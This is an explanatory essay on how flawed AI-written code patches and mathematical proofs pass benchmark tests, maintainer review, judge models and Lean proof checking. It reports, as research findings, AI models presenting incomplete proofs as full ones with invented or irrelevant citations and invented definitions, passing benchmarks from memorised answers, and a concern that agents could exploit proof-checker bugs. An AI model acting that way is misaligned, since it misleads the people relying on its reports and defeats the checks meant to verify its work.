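Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The patches came from three coding systems, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so the researchers first ran all the other test files. They found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) had broken something else.

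They then built PatchDiff, a program that compares a model's patch with the one the project's developers wrote. It looks for a test that one patch passes and the other fails.

1. PatchDiff runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the code that either patch changed.
2. From the functions that the developers' tests call directly, it selects up to ten that are the fewest steps from the changed code.
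3. It gives GPT-4o mini both patches, the surrounding code and examples of how existing tests reach it. The model compares the patches and writes ten sets of tests for each function. If a set doesn't separate the patches and contains tests that fail on both, the model can try to repair it twice.
4. PatchDiff runs each promising test 20 times on each patch. It keeps the test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

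One of its findings concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but with automatic evaluation switched off it also rejected the ordinary point (1, 2), because a faulty check treated every coordinate as imaginary in that mode. CodeStory's patch skipped the check when evaluation was off. The point (1, 2) then worked, and the patch passed the benchmark's tests.

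The developers had instead corrected the check to test whether the imaginary part was actually non-zero. PatchDiff's test tried to create a point with the imaginary coordinate *i* while evaluation was off. The developers' version rejected the invalid point, but CodeStory's created it.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed every test the developers wrote. In a set of 133 patches, PatchDiff found differences in 56, while two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none. The generators had trouble running on these projects; Pynguin produced tests for only 3 of the patches and CoverUp for 40.

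A patch that behaves differently from the developers' patch isn't necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 77 of the 260 such patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect (28.6%) and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51 (66.2%). Half of the incorrect patches fixed the issue but damaged another feature, and 6 fixed only part of the issue.

To estimate how many passing patches were wrong, Wang and colleagues applied the 28.6% to all 260, which gives about 74. They added 23 patches that PatchDiff had not flagged but that failed the developers' other tests. The total is about 97 of 877. Their own figure is 11.0%, which means that the three systems' *resolution rates*, the share of issues they appeared to solve, were too high by 6.4 percentage points on average. (The paper's abstract gives 6.2.)

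Sampling error alone could put the estimate anywhere from roughly 8% to 14%. The undecided patches add more uncertainty, because the 11.0% counts them all as correct, and the figure would be about 31% if they were all wrong. PatchDiff can also miss wrong patches.

In the undecided cases, as with the leftover cent, the request leaves open which behaviour is right. One issue concerned an error that appeared when someone saved a figure to a file in Matplotlib, a plotting library. CodeStory's patch removed the error, but a reloaded figure no longer had its canvas, the object it is drawn on. The developers' patch kept the canvas available. The issue doesn't specify whether it should be.

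### Tests that reject correct code

A test suite can be too strict as well as too weak. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly for this reason. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks.

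In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A correct solution that names the function differently fails on import, before any test checks its behaviour.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One task describes a single bug in a SymPy function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The developers had fixed three issues at once, and the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

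About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months and was already within 3 points of that level, so there was little room left to measure improvement.

Models could sometimes pass the unfair tests by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes, which suggests that all three models' training data included them. A pass on such a task is weak evidence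 that the model could have solved it without remembering the answer.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Over eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. In some broken tasks, the tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. The benchmark therefore accepts some incorrect code as well as rejecting some correct code, and we can't tell from an overall score how far these errors cancel out.

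### Would the maintainers accept it?

The maintainers of an open-source project can reject a change that passes the tests. A contributor proposes a change to the code in a *pull request*, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by AI models. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each patch.

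They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had really merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust the models' results:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of patches accepted ÷ 0.68

If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted acceptance rate is 50%. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were still 24.2 percentage points below their test scores. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

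The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as strict with good AI patches as with good human ones. It also depends on only 47 human patches, so the 68% baseline could easily be off by 13 points in either direction. A model with a raw rate of 34% would have an adjusted rate of 62% if the true baseline were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

The study differed from ordinary code review in ways that could have affected the results. Maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, and some may have recognised the human patches. The models had one attempt each, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. It tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

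METR also checked for false rejections. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a patch worth merging. OpenAI's audit found a much higher rate, but OpenAI deliberately selected tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR's check also required a maintainer to accept the whole patch, so a working but badly written patch would not have counted as a false rejection. With only 27 issues, the true rate could be close to one in five.

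### When a refusal doesn't mean the program is wrong

METR's maintainers gave a main reason for refusing each patch: it didn't work, it broke other code, or its code was poor quality. Only the first two are structural errors. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that many of the refusals were for basic functional errors rather than style. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models. A model's merge rate can therefore rise even if its patches fail or break other code just as often.

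Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has a benchmark called FrontierCode that checks these aspects separately. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) say that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The table lists what the benchmark checks and whether a failure would be a structural error.

| What FrontierCode checks | How | Is a failure a structural error? |
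|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Tests, which a language model may adapt to fit the solution | Yes, if the tests are fair |
| No damage to existing features | Commands that must finish without an error | Yes |
| Clean build and formatting | Commands that must finish without an error | Only if the program no longer works |
| Useful new tests | The model's own tests must fail on the unfixed code | No, but the tests may not detect the bug |
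| Limited scope | Limits on which files and how many lines may change | Only if the extra changes cause wrong behaviour |
| Readable, conventional code | A language model reviews the patch | No |

Running a model's new tests on the unfixed code is an easy way to catch useless ones. If someone repaired the bill-splitting function and added a test with 1,000 cents and 4 people, the test would pass before and after the repair, so it could not reveal the bug. A test that always fails would also fail on the unfixed code, so the tests must pass on the repaired code too.

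Adapting the tests addresses the `get_annotation` problem. A language model edits names and other superficial details so that the same tests can run on differently written solutions. It may edit the solution's code as well as the tests, so a careless edit could hide a real error or introduce one.

Some FrontierCode criteria are *blockers*, and a patch that fails any of them gets a score of zero. Blockers can cover design as well as behaviour. In one task, models had to send every warning in a program through a new function called `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text as with the approved solution, but the patch fails. If somebody later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, the warning would be split between two places. This gives the maintainer a good reason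 to refuse the patch, although the program has no structural error yet.

Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere in the announcement they apply the 81% to false positives and false negatives together. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes the claim hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the benchmark "Not enough info", while its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels that benchmark "Flawed".

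### FrontierCode 2.0

The second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), has larger tasks and stricter criteria. It puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a model should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug. A patch that fixes only the part named in the request is a structural error because the program still behaves wrongly.

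| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to 28. Stricter criteria may have exposed weaknesses that the earlier version missed, but Cognition also made the tasks bigger and drew them from more projects, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed.

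Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, but its 45.5% is an average score, not the share of its patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch that clears every blocker earns a score of up to 100% that also depends on the other criteria, so at least 45.5% of the model's attempts must have cleared every blocker. If those patches averaged 70%, about 65% of attempts would have cleared every blocker. The score also doesn't separate the remaining attempts that behaved wrongly from those that failed on design or scope.

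Merged human code isn't a perfect standard either. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition's audits often found subtle cases that the original change handled badly, though not every difference necessarily corrects an error. In differential testing, PatchDiff treats the developers' patch as the reference, so if that patch is wrong, a correct model patch will look suspicious and one that repeats the developers' mistake will look fine.

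### Security flaws

Functional tests mostly use inputs that ordinary users might send, but an attacker looks for an input that makes the program misbehave. Suppose one input in 10,000 gets past a program's security check. A thousand random tests would miss the flaw about 90% of the time, but an attacker may find it by reading the code.

A SWE-bench Verified task that OpenAI discusses shows how small such a gap can be. Django checked usernames against a pattern of permitted characters that ended in `$`. In Python, `$` matches at the end of a text but also just before a final newline. Django would therefore reject a name containing a space but accept "alice" followed by an invisible newline. On a site that relied on this check alone, someone could register a second account whose name looked the same on screen. Tests with ordinary names and obviously forbidden characters would all pass. The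 fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text.

A property-based test could check that every accepted name contains only permitted characters, but it would catch this flaw only if its input generator sometimes put a newline at the end of an otherwise valid name. Security testing therefore depends heavily on someone thinking of the right kind of unusual input. Ruling out all such inputs requires a proof about the program rather than more tests.

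Human review doesn't reliably catch these flaws. FrontierCode 2.0 includes security patches. While auditing its tasks, one of Cognition's AI agents found a vulnerability in code that a project had already merged. People at Cognition confirmed it and told the maintainers.

But suspicious code isn't always exploitable. A function may fail to check that a position lies within a list, but if every part of the program that calls it passes only valid positions, the missing check does no harm. A bug-finding evaluation described by AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, therefore counts a defect only if it has a concrete consequence, such as a crash or lost data, and excludes style, formatting and design preferences. Counting every missing check as a vulnerability would overstate how much code is insecure, though functional tests alone would miss some real vulnerabilities.

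### How well reviewers find the errors

Reviewers who can run a program still miss many errors. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment missed many even before training made the programs more misleading. Experts with more time would probably do better.

Experts can't settle every case, though. Wang and colleagues couldn't decide whether the suspicious patches were correct in two-thirds of cases, even with the issue, the developers' patch and a test that showed exactly how the suspicious patch differed from it. METR's maintainers would have asked for changes to about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. But they rated around 85% of those patches as at least 80% ready, so much of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches.

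In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, people and AI agents both looked for faulty tasks rather than faulty patches. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task. The agents and researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and the engineers identified 249.

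The largest difference was in tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents' route. OpenAI concludes that the agents' route undercounted problems. To notice a weak test, a reviewer has to imagine a wrong program that would pass it, which is harder than noticing that a test demands a function name nobody mentioned. An agent reviewing a patch would have the same difficulty, because if it doesn't think of splitting 1,000 cents among 3 people, it has no reason to reject the bill-splitting function.

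## How do wrong proofs get past expert readers and judge models?

A reader can't test a natural-language proof by running it, as they could a program, so they have to follow the argument and decide whether each step holds.

### One false step

A false step in a proof can seem obviously true. A problem from *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a collection of university-level proof problems, provides an example. Among 100 people at a conference, any 50 know at least 60 people between them. Several lists each contain at least 90 of the 100 names. The task is to prove that it is possible to choose one person from each list, in order, so that each person knows the next. The same person may be chosen more than once.

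A tempting proof starts with any person on the first list. The group is so well connected, and the second list leaves out so few people, that this person must know someone on the second list. The proof then picks that someone and continues to the third list.

The step fails because the condition applies to groups of 50 people, and one person might know only one other, who could be among the ten missing from the second list. A correct proof keeps track of everyone the chain could reach. At least 50 people on the first list together know at least 60 people, and the second list leaves out at most 10 of those. So the chain can reach at least 50 people on the second list and, by the same reasoning, at least 50 on every later one. Choosing anyone reachable on the last list and working backwards gives the chain.

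The tempting proof reaches a true conclusion, but it earns at most half marks under the marking scheme. A reader who checked only the conclusion could not tell the two proofs apart.

Every step after a false one can still be valid. If a theorem follows correctly from a false lemma, a reader who checks only the theorem's own proof will find no error. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes software that traces such dependencies. When a review finds an error in a lemma, the software flags every result that relies on it.

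An error does much less harm when the rest of the proof doesn't depend on it. In First Proof's second batch, one accepted solution included an outline of its strategy that a referee considered misleading at best. The technical argument didn't use the outline, so the proof was still correct.

### First Proof's second batch

First Proof's first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check. For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees.

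Mathematicians contributed ten unpublished problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. In half-hour trials beforehand, ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of them. Four systems then had 24 hours and no human help. They produced 39 submissions instead of 40 because errors in OpenAI's interface left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6. The referees did not know which system had written each proof. The table counts the editors' final verdicts, as Abouzaid and colleagues report them.

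| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The first two verdicts count as passes, so 17 of the 39 submissions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Technical faults corrupted some of Momus's runs, which may explain part of its poor result.

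Whether an error called for minor or major revisions depended on how far it spread. Referees chose minor revisions if they would trust another expert to fix the error without checking the repair. Referees could not rate a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however badly it was written or referenced, which kept complaints about style from counting as mathematical errors.

At least five of the 22 failed submissions were presented as incomplete. Most of the failures that could mislead a reader were presented as full proofs.

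### Three recurring faults

Many submissions worked through routine material in detail, then asserted the hardest step without proving it. Problem 8, for example, concerned matroids, abstract structures that generalise linear independence. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer was mostly clear and spent a long time on easy material. At the crucial step, the model gave a vague paragraph, appealed to "standard arguments" and cited well-known works that had no bearing on the claim.

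This arrangement makes spot checks even less useful, because most of them will land on sound pages. Those pages may also make the reader more willing to trust the hard step.

**Some citations do not support the claim.** Referees found wrong, irrelevant or invented citations in at least 13 of the 39 submissions. On the probability problem, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both relied on two lemmas that do not appear to be in the published work they cited. Even a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas is a form of an open conjecture. The UCLA harness also runs on GPT-5.5 Pro, so the similarity between the two submissions was not independent evidence that the lemmas were true.

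A bad citation can also hide a gap in an argument whose conclusion is probably right. ProofCouncil's answer to the matroid problem cited two works at its key point, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a lot of time trying to fill the gap. They thought the missing claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether to reject the submission or ask for major revisions.

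Other wrong citations are easy to repair because someone else has proved the required result. In a problem about paper Möbius bands, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro credited a smooth construction to an author whose version was not smooth enough for the argument. A later paper by other mathematicians contains a construction that is smooth enough, and the submission passed with minor revisions.

A proof can correctly show that certain conditions imply the desired conclusion without showing that the conditions hold. On problem 5, about a random process, the UCLA harness assembled several conditions that would imply the answer but proved none of them, as noted in its output. On problem 10, about algebras of operators, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had a coherent strategy but did not prove the central lemmas. For the main technical result, it cited a paper without explaining how to apply it.

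Momus went further on the same problem and invented a definition of the property it had to establish. It cited a paper that predates the property's general definition. Even careful reasoning from the invented definition would have been about a different property.

### Readability and correctness

The quality of the writing was a poor guide to whether these proofs were correct.

| Submission | What referees thought of the writing | Result |
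|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, problem 8 | Generally lucid | Rejected |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, problem 6 | Not well written | Essentially flawless |
| UCLA, problem 6 | Very hard to check line by line | Essentially flawless |
| UCLA, problem 7 | Far too long, with an important term left undefined | Correct, minor revisions |

A reader who trusted clear writing would have accepted the first of these proofs and might have rejected the other three. These cases show that style can lead a reader to accept a wrong proof or reject a correct one, but they don't measure how often it misleads experts.

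### How referees found the errors

Some errors were quick to expose without following the whole argument. Problem 4 concerned maps between four-dimensional boxes, and Momus's answer stated two false inequalities on its first page. A referee imagined scaling both boxes by a factor of *c*. This multiplies one side of each inequality by *c*⁴ and the other by *c*⁵, so each inequality must fail for boxes that are either large enough or small enough.

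Other quick checks included finding a counterexample to a lemma and looking up a cited theorem. A missing argument takes much longer to assess. ProofCouncil's approach to problem 10 was sound, but one referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite the proof and fix its problems.

Referees can also doubt a correct step. One questioned a step in UCLA's Möbius band solution that turned out to follow immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. First Proof can't show how many wrong proofs got past the referees, because it used their judgments as the standard of correctness. Measuring that would require giving the referees proofs with known errors.

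### The third batch

In October 2026 five systems attempted ten new problems, and 30 reviewers scored the results separately for correctness, exposition and attribution (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). Wrong answers could now score below zero, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no correct proof.

Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank scores 0. If a system's chance of being right is *p*, submitting earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so it should submit only if *p* is above one half. Without the penalty, a system loses nothing by submitting every wrong proof it writes, and the referees have to read them all.

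First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten problems right for $36, and that ProofCouncil, which uses Astra among other models, got nine right for $1,888. Astra submitted an answer to every problem despite the penalty, so three were wrong. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000, and all its submissions had major errors. Spending more can improve on a single attempt by the same model, but it evidently doesn't guarantee a correct proof.

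Seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions were correct, but only four had adequate citations, so at least three correct proofs were poorly referenced. ProofCouncil had adequate citations in seven of its solutions, but a third of its answers got negative average scores for exposition. Scoring correctness, citations and exposition separately keeps these weaknesses from hiding that most of the proofs were right.

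The problems differed from those in June, so comparing the two batches doesn't measure progress precisely. Still, every problem in the third batch had a correct solution from at least one system, while in June no system made substantial progress on problem 4.

A judge model's verdict is weaker evidence than an expert's. Ansatz, the research system described in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, later also attempted the second batch. Its own verifier accepted full solutions to nine of the ten problems, including problem 4. The paper warns that such model-assessed results differ from expert validation. The size of any difference depends on how many wrong proofs the judge accepts.

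### Seven judges and 48 experts

QEDBench measured this on 272 problems in ten subjects, at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The graders gave full credit to any complete and correct proof, even if it took a different route from the reference solution.

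The possible scores were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and a proof passed with at least 0.9. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven judge models graded the same proofs, and the table shows three of the models.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Share of accepted proofs that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | 17% |
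| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | 27% |

Gonzalez and colleagues report the first two columns and DeepSeek-V3's rate of false rejections. The remaining figures follow from the experts' pass rate. For example, correct proofs that DeepSeek-V3 passed make up 0.677 × 0.877 = 0.594 of all proofs, and wrong proofs that it passed make up 0.323 × 0.396 = 0.128, so it passed 72.2% in total.

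DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' overall pass rate, but it accepted two in five wrong proofs. It also rejected some correct proofs, which offset much of the effect on its pass rate. A judge's pass rate can therefore be close to the experts' even when it accepts many wrong proofs.

The proofs counted as wrong include those that experts scored at 0.75, which may contain one small, isolated mistake. If a judge gave such a proof 0.9, it counted as a false acceptance. The rates therefore overstate how often judges missed a fatal error. The judges also had to give a score before writing any justification. They might have done better if they had written out their analysis first, although some models may reason internally before answering.

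### Why the judges and experts differed

The judge models overscored proofs most in subjects where wrong proofs were common. In combinatorics, which often requires constructing a particular object or matching, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's 0.30 above. The experts passed only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's combinatorics proofs.

If GPT-5.2 Pro's overall error rates applied to those proofs, it would accept about 25 correct proofs and 28 wrong ones out of every 100, so more than half of the proofs it accepted would be wrong. Across the whole collection, only about one in six of the proofs it accepts is wrong.

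In complex analysis, by contrast, the judge models scored proofs lower than the experts did, by an average of 0.15 for Grok 4 and 0.14 for DeepSeek-V3. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accepted standard steps left implicit, while the judges marked proofs down for omitting them. To distinguish a harmless gap that any specialist can fill from a gap at the hard step that invalidates the proof, a judge has to know which steps are hard.

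Formatting had a small effect, so correcting for it would leave most of the problem unsolved. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more LaTeX, the notation used to typeset mathematics. The correlations were 0.157 and 0.169, so formatting would account for under 3% of the variation in scores. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such preference but still accepted 38% of wrong proofs.

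More detailed marking instructions did not bring GPT-5.2 Pro's scores closer to the experts' either. The correlation was 0.69 under a general marking scheme and 0.67 under a stricter scheme tied to the course. The judge barely responded to the change, but because the experts graded only with the general scheme, the comparison can't show whether the judge applied the stricter one well.

None of these judges is newer than December 2025, so their error rates don't describe the newest models. Gonzalez and colleagues also cite earlier work in which judge models recognised over 96% of correct outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Testing a judge only on correct proofs would hide this weakness.

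### Planted errors

The TROJAN study of October 2026 took solutions to problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and planted errors in them. It measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which penalises large differences between scores more than small ones:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two graders' scores ÷ average squared difference if their scores were paired at random)

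The agreement score is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than random pairing would. USAMO solutions receive 0 to 7 points. If one grader gives a proof 7 and another gives it 0, the squared difference is 49, so that disagreement counts as much as 49 one-point disagreements.

Expert agreement in the TROJAN study was 0.76, higher than for any model tested, so experts were the better graders, but they were far from interchangeable. Agreement of 0.76 means that the average squared difference between graders' scores is 24% of what random pairing would give. If random pairing gave an average of 10, the actual average would be 2.4, or a typical difference of about one and a half points.

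Kappa doesn't show whether a grader is too generous or too strict. ProofGrader, an automatic grader of competition-style proofs, gave too much credit about as often as too little. Automatic graders are therefore not always too generous, although Llama 4 Maverick was strongly lenient on QEDBench. Balanced errors can still be large when grading either proofs or videos.

Results on planted errors and on ordinary AI proofs can also differ because planted errors may give the grader fewer clues. Changing one step in a correct solution leaves the rest sound. A proof that a model gets wrong on its own may have other visible problems, such as an invented definition or an answer that never reaches the conclusion.

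### Proofs of false statements

Every proof of a false statement contains an error, so a reader who finds a counterexample can reject the proof, however long, without finding the faulty step. For example, the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* holds for every *n* from 0 to 39, so a reader who tries a few cases may believe it. But for *n* = 40 the expression equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

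QEDBench includes problems that ask for proofs of false statements. On one such problem in abstract algebra, the experts gave the proofs 0, but nearly every judge model gave them 0.9 or 1. These judges evidently did not check whether the statement was true before assessing the proof.

Models also make this mistake when writing proofs. BrokenArXiv tests whether models claim to have proved false statements. In First Proof's second batch, Momus chose the wrong answer on problems 1 and 8 and then tried to prove it. On problem 1, it added an unnecessary assumption and spent most of its effort verifying that assumption.

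A judge is most vulnerable to a proof of a false statement when it assumes the statement is true. It may look for missing steps and find some justification for each step, when a search for a counterexample could have shown sooner that the statement is false.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written on 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

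OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 had needed repairs by October 10. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for mathematics at the research frontier.

The 17 known cases make up about 2.4% of the manuscripts, but this is not an error rate. Readers can report errors only in manuscripts they have checked, and four days is a short time to check hundreds of research papers.

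Even a screening process that rarely errs can let through many wrong proofs if the model attempts enough problems. Suppose the model failed on about 3,600 problems but wrote a convincing proof for each, and screening wrongly accepted 1% of them. Then 36 wrong proofs would be published, equal to about a tenth of the 372 problems in the release. The selection process therefore matters as much as the model. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders know little about how the others were produced and chosen.

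An audit of eleven of the preprints found mistakes in every one, although their main conclusions survived. If those eleven were a random sample, we can be 95% confident that at least about 76% of the preprints contain mistakes. By the same calculation, the main conclusion could fail in as many as 24% of them, because a sample of eleven can miss a problem of that size.

The audit's two findings are compatible because a mistake may affect only a side remark or a repairable step. The surviving conclusions matter most to a reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true. A reader who wants to reuse a lemma also needs to know where the mistakes were, because a faulty lemma could invalidate a new proof even if it did not affect the original paper's conclusion.

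About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

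## What does a computer-checked proof settle, and what can it miss?

OpenAI's computer-checked proofs are written in Lean, a language Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, as Hales reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had generated 13 million lines in 11 days. Nobody will read all those lines closely, so anyone who trusts the result relies on the checker.

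### How Lean checks a step

In Lean, every proof has a *type*, which is the statement it proves. A small program called the *kernel* works out the type from the parts of the proof and compares it with the theorem's statement.

Suppose h is a proof of "P and Q", and the theorem to prove is "Q and P". The kernel's rules allow a proof to split h into a proof of P and a proof of Q, and join them in either order. Putting the proof of Q first gives a proof of "Q and P", so the kernel accepts it. Putting the proof of P first gives a proof of "P and Q", which the kernel rejects because that statement doesn't match the theorem.

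A research proof may contain millions of such steps. Whenever a step uses a lemma, the kernel requires a proof of the lemma and of every condition the lemma needs. This requirement would have stopped several errors in First Proof's second batch. The kernel would reject an invented theorem because it has no proof. It would also reject a result that holds almost everywhere when the step needs one that holds everywhere, because the two have different types.

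Lean does allow gaps if someone marks them. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and anyone can add an axiom that assumes the result to be proved. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem relies on, including any use of `sorry`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice. If the list contains no others, the kernel's acceptance means the formal statement follows from those axioms and the definitions it uses.

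### Bugs in the checker

A bug in a proof checker can make it accept an invalid proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless asked to.

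Bugs outside the kernel have let bad proofs through. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one such bug in older versions of Lean, which made a proof-search command report success when no theorem had passed the kernel. It affected at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

The usual protection is to export the finished proof and run it through several checkers written by different programmers, hoping they don't share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false one.

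### Three versions of one theorem

Even a perfect checker can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The kernel doesn't test *faithfulness*, which is whether the formal statement matches its intended meaning.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

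Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) give three Lean versions of the extreme value theorem in *The Faithfulness Gap*. By this theorem, a continuous function f on a compact set K reaches a largest value somewhere in K. A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded.

| Version | What it says about f and K | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| A | If K is not empty, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | Yes |
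| B | There is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | No, it is false when K is empty |
| C | If K is not empty, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | It is true, but says almost nothing |
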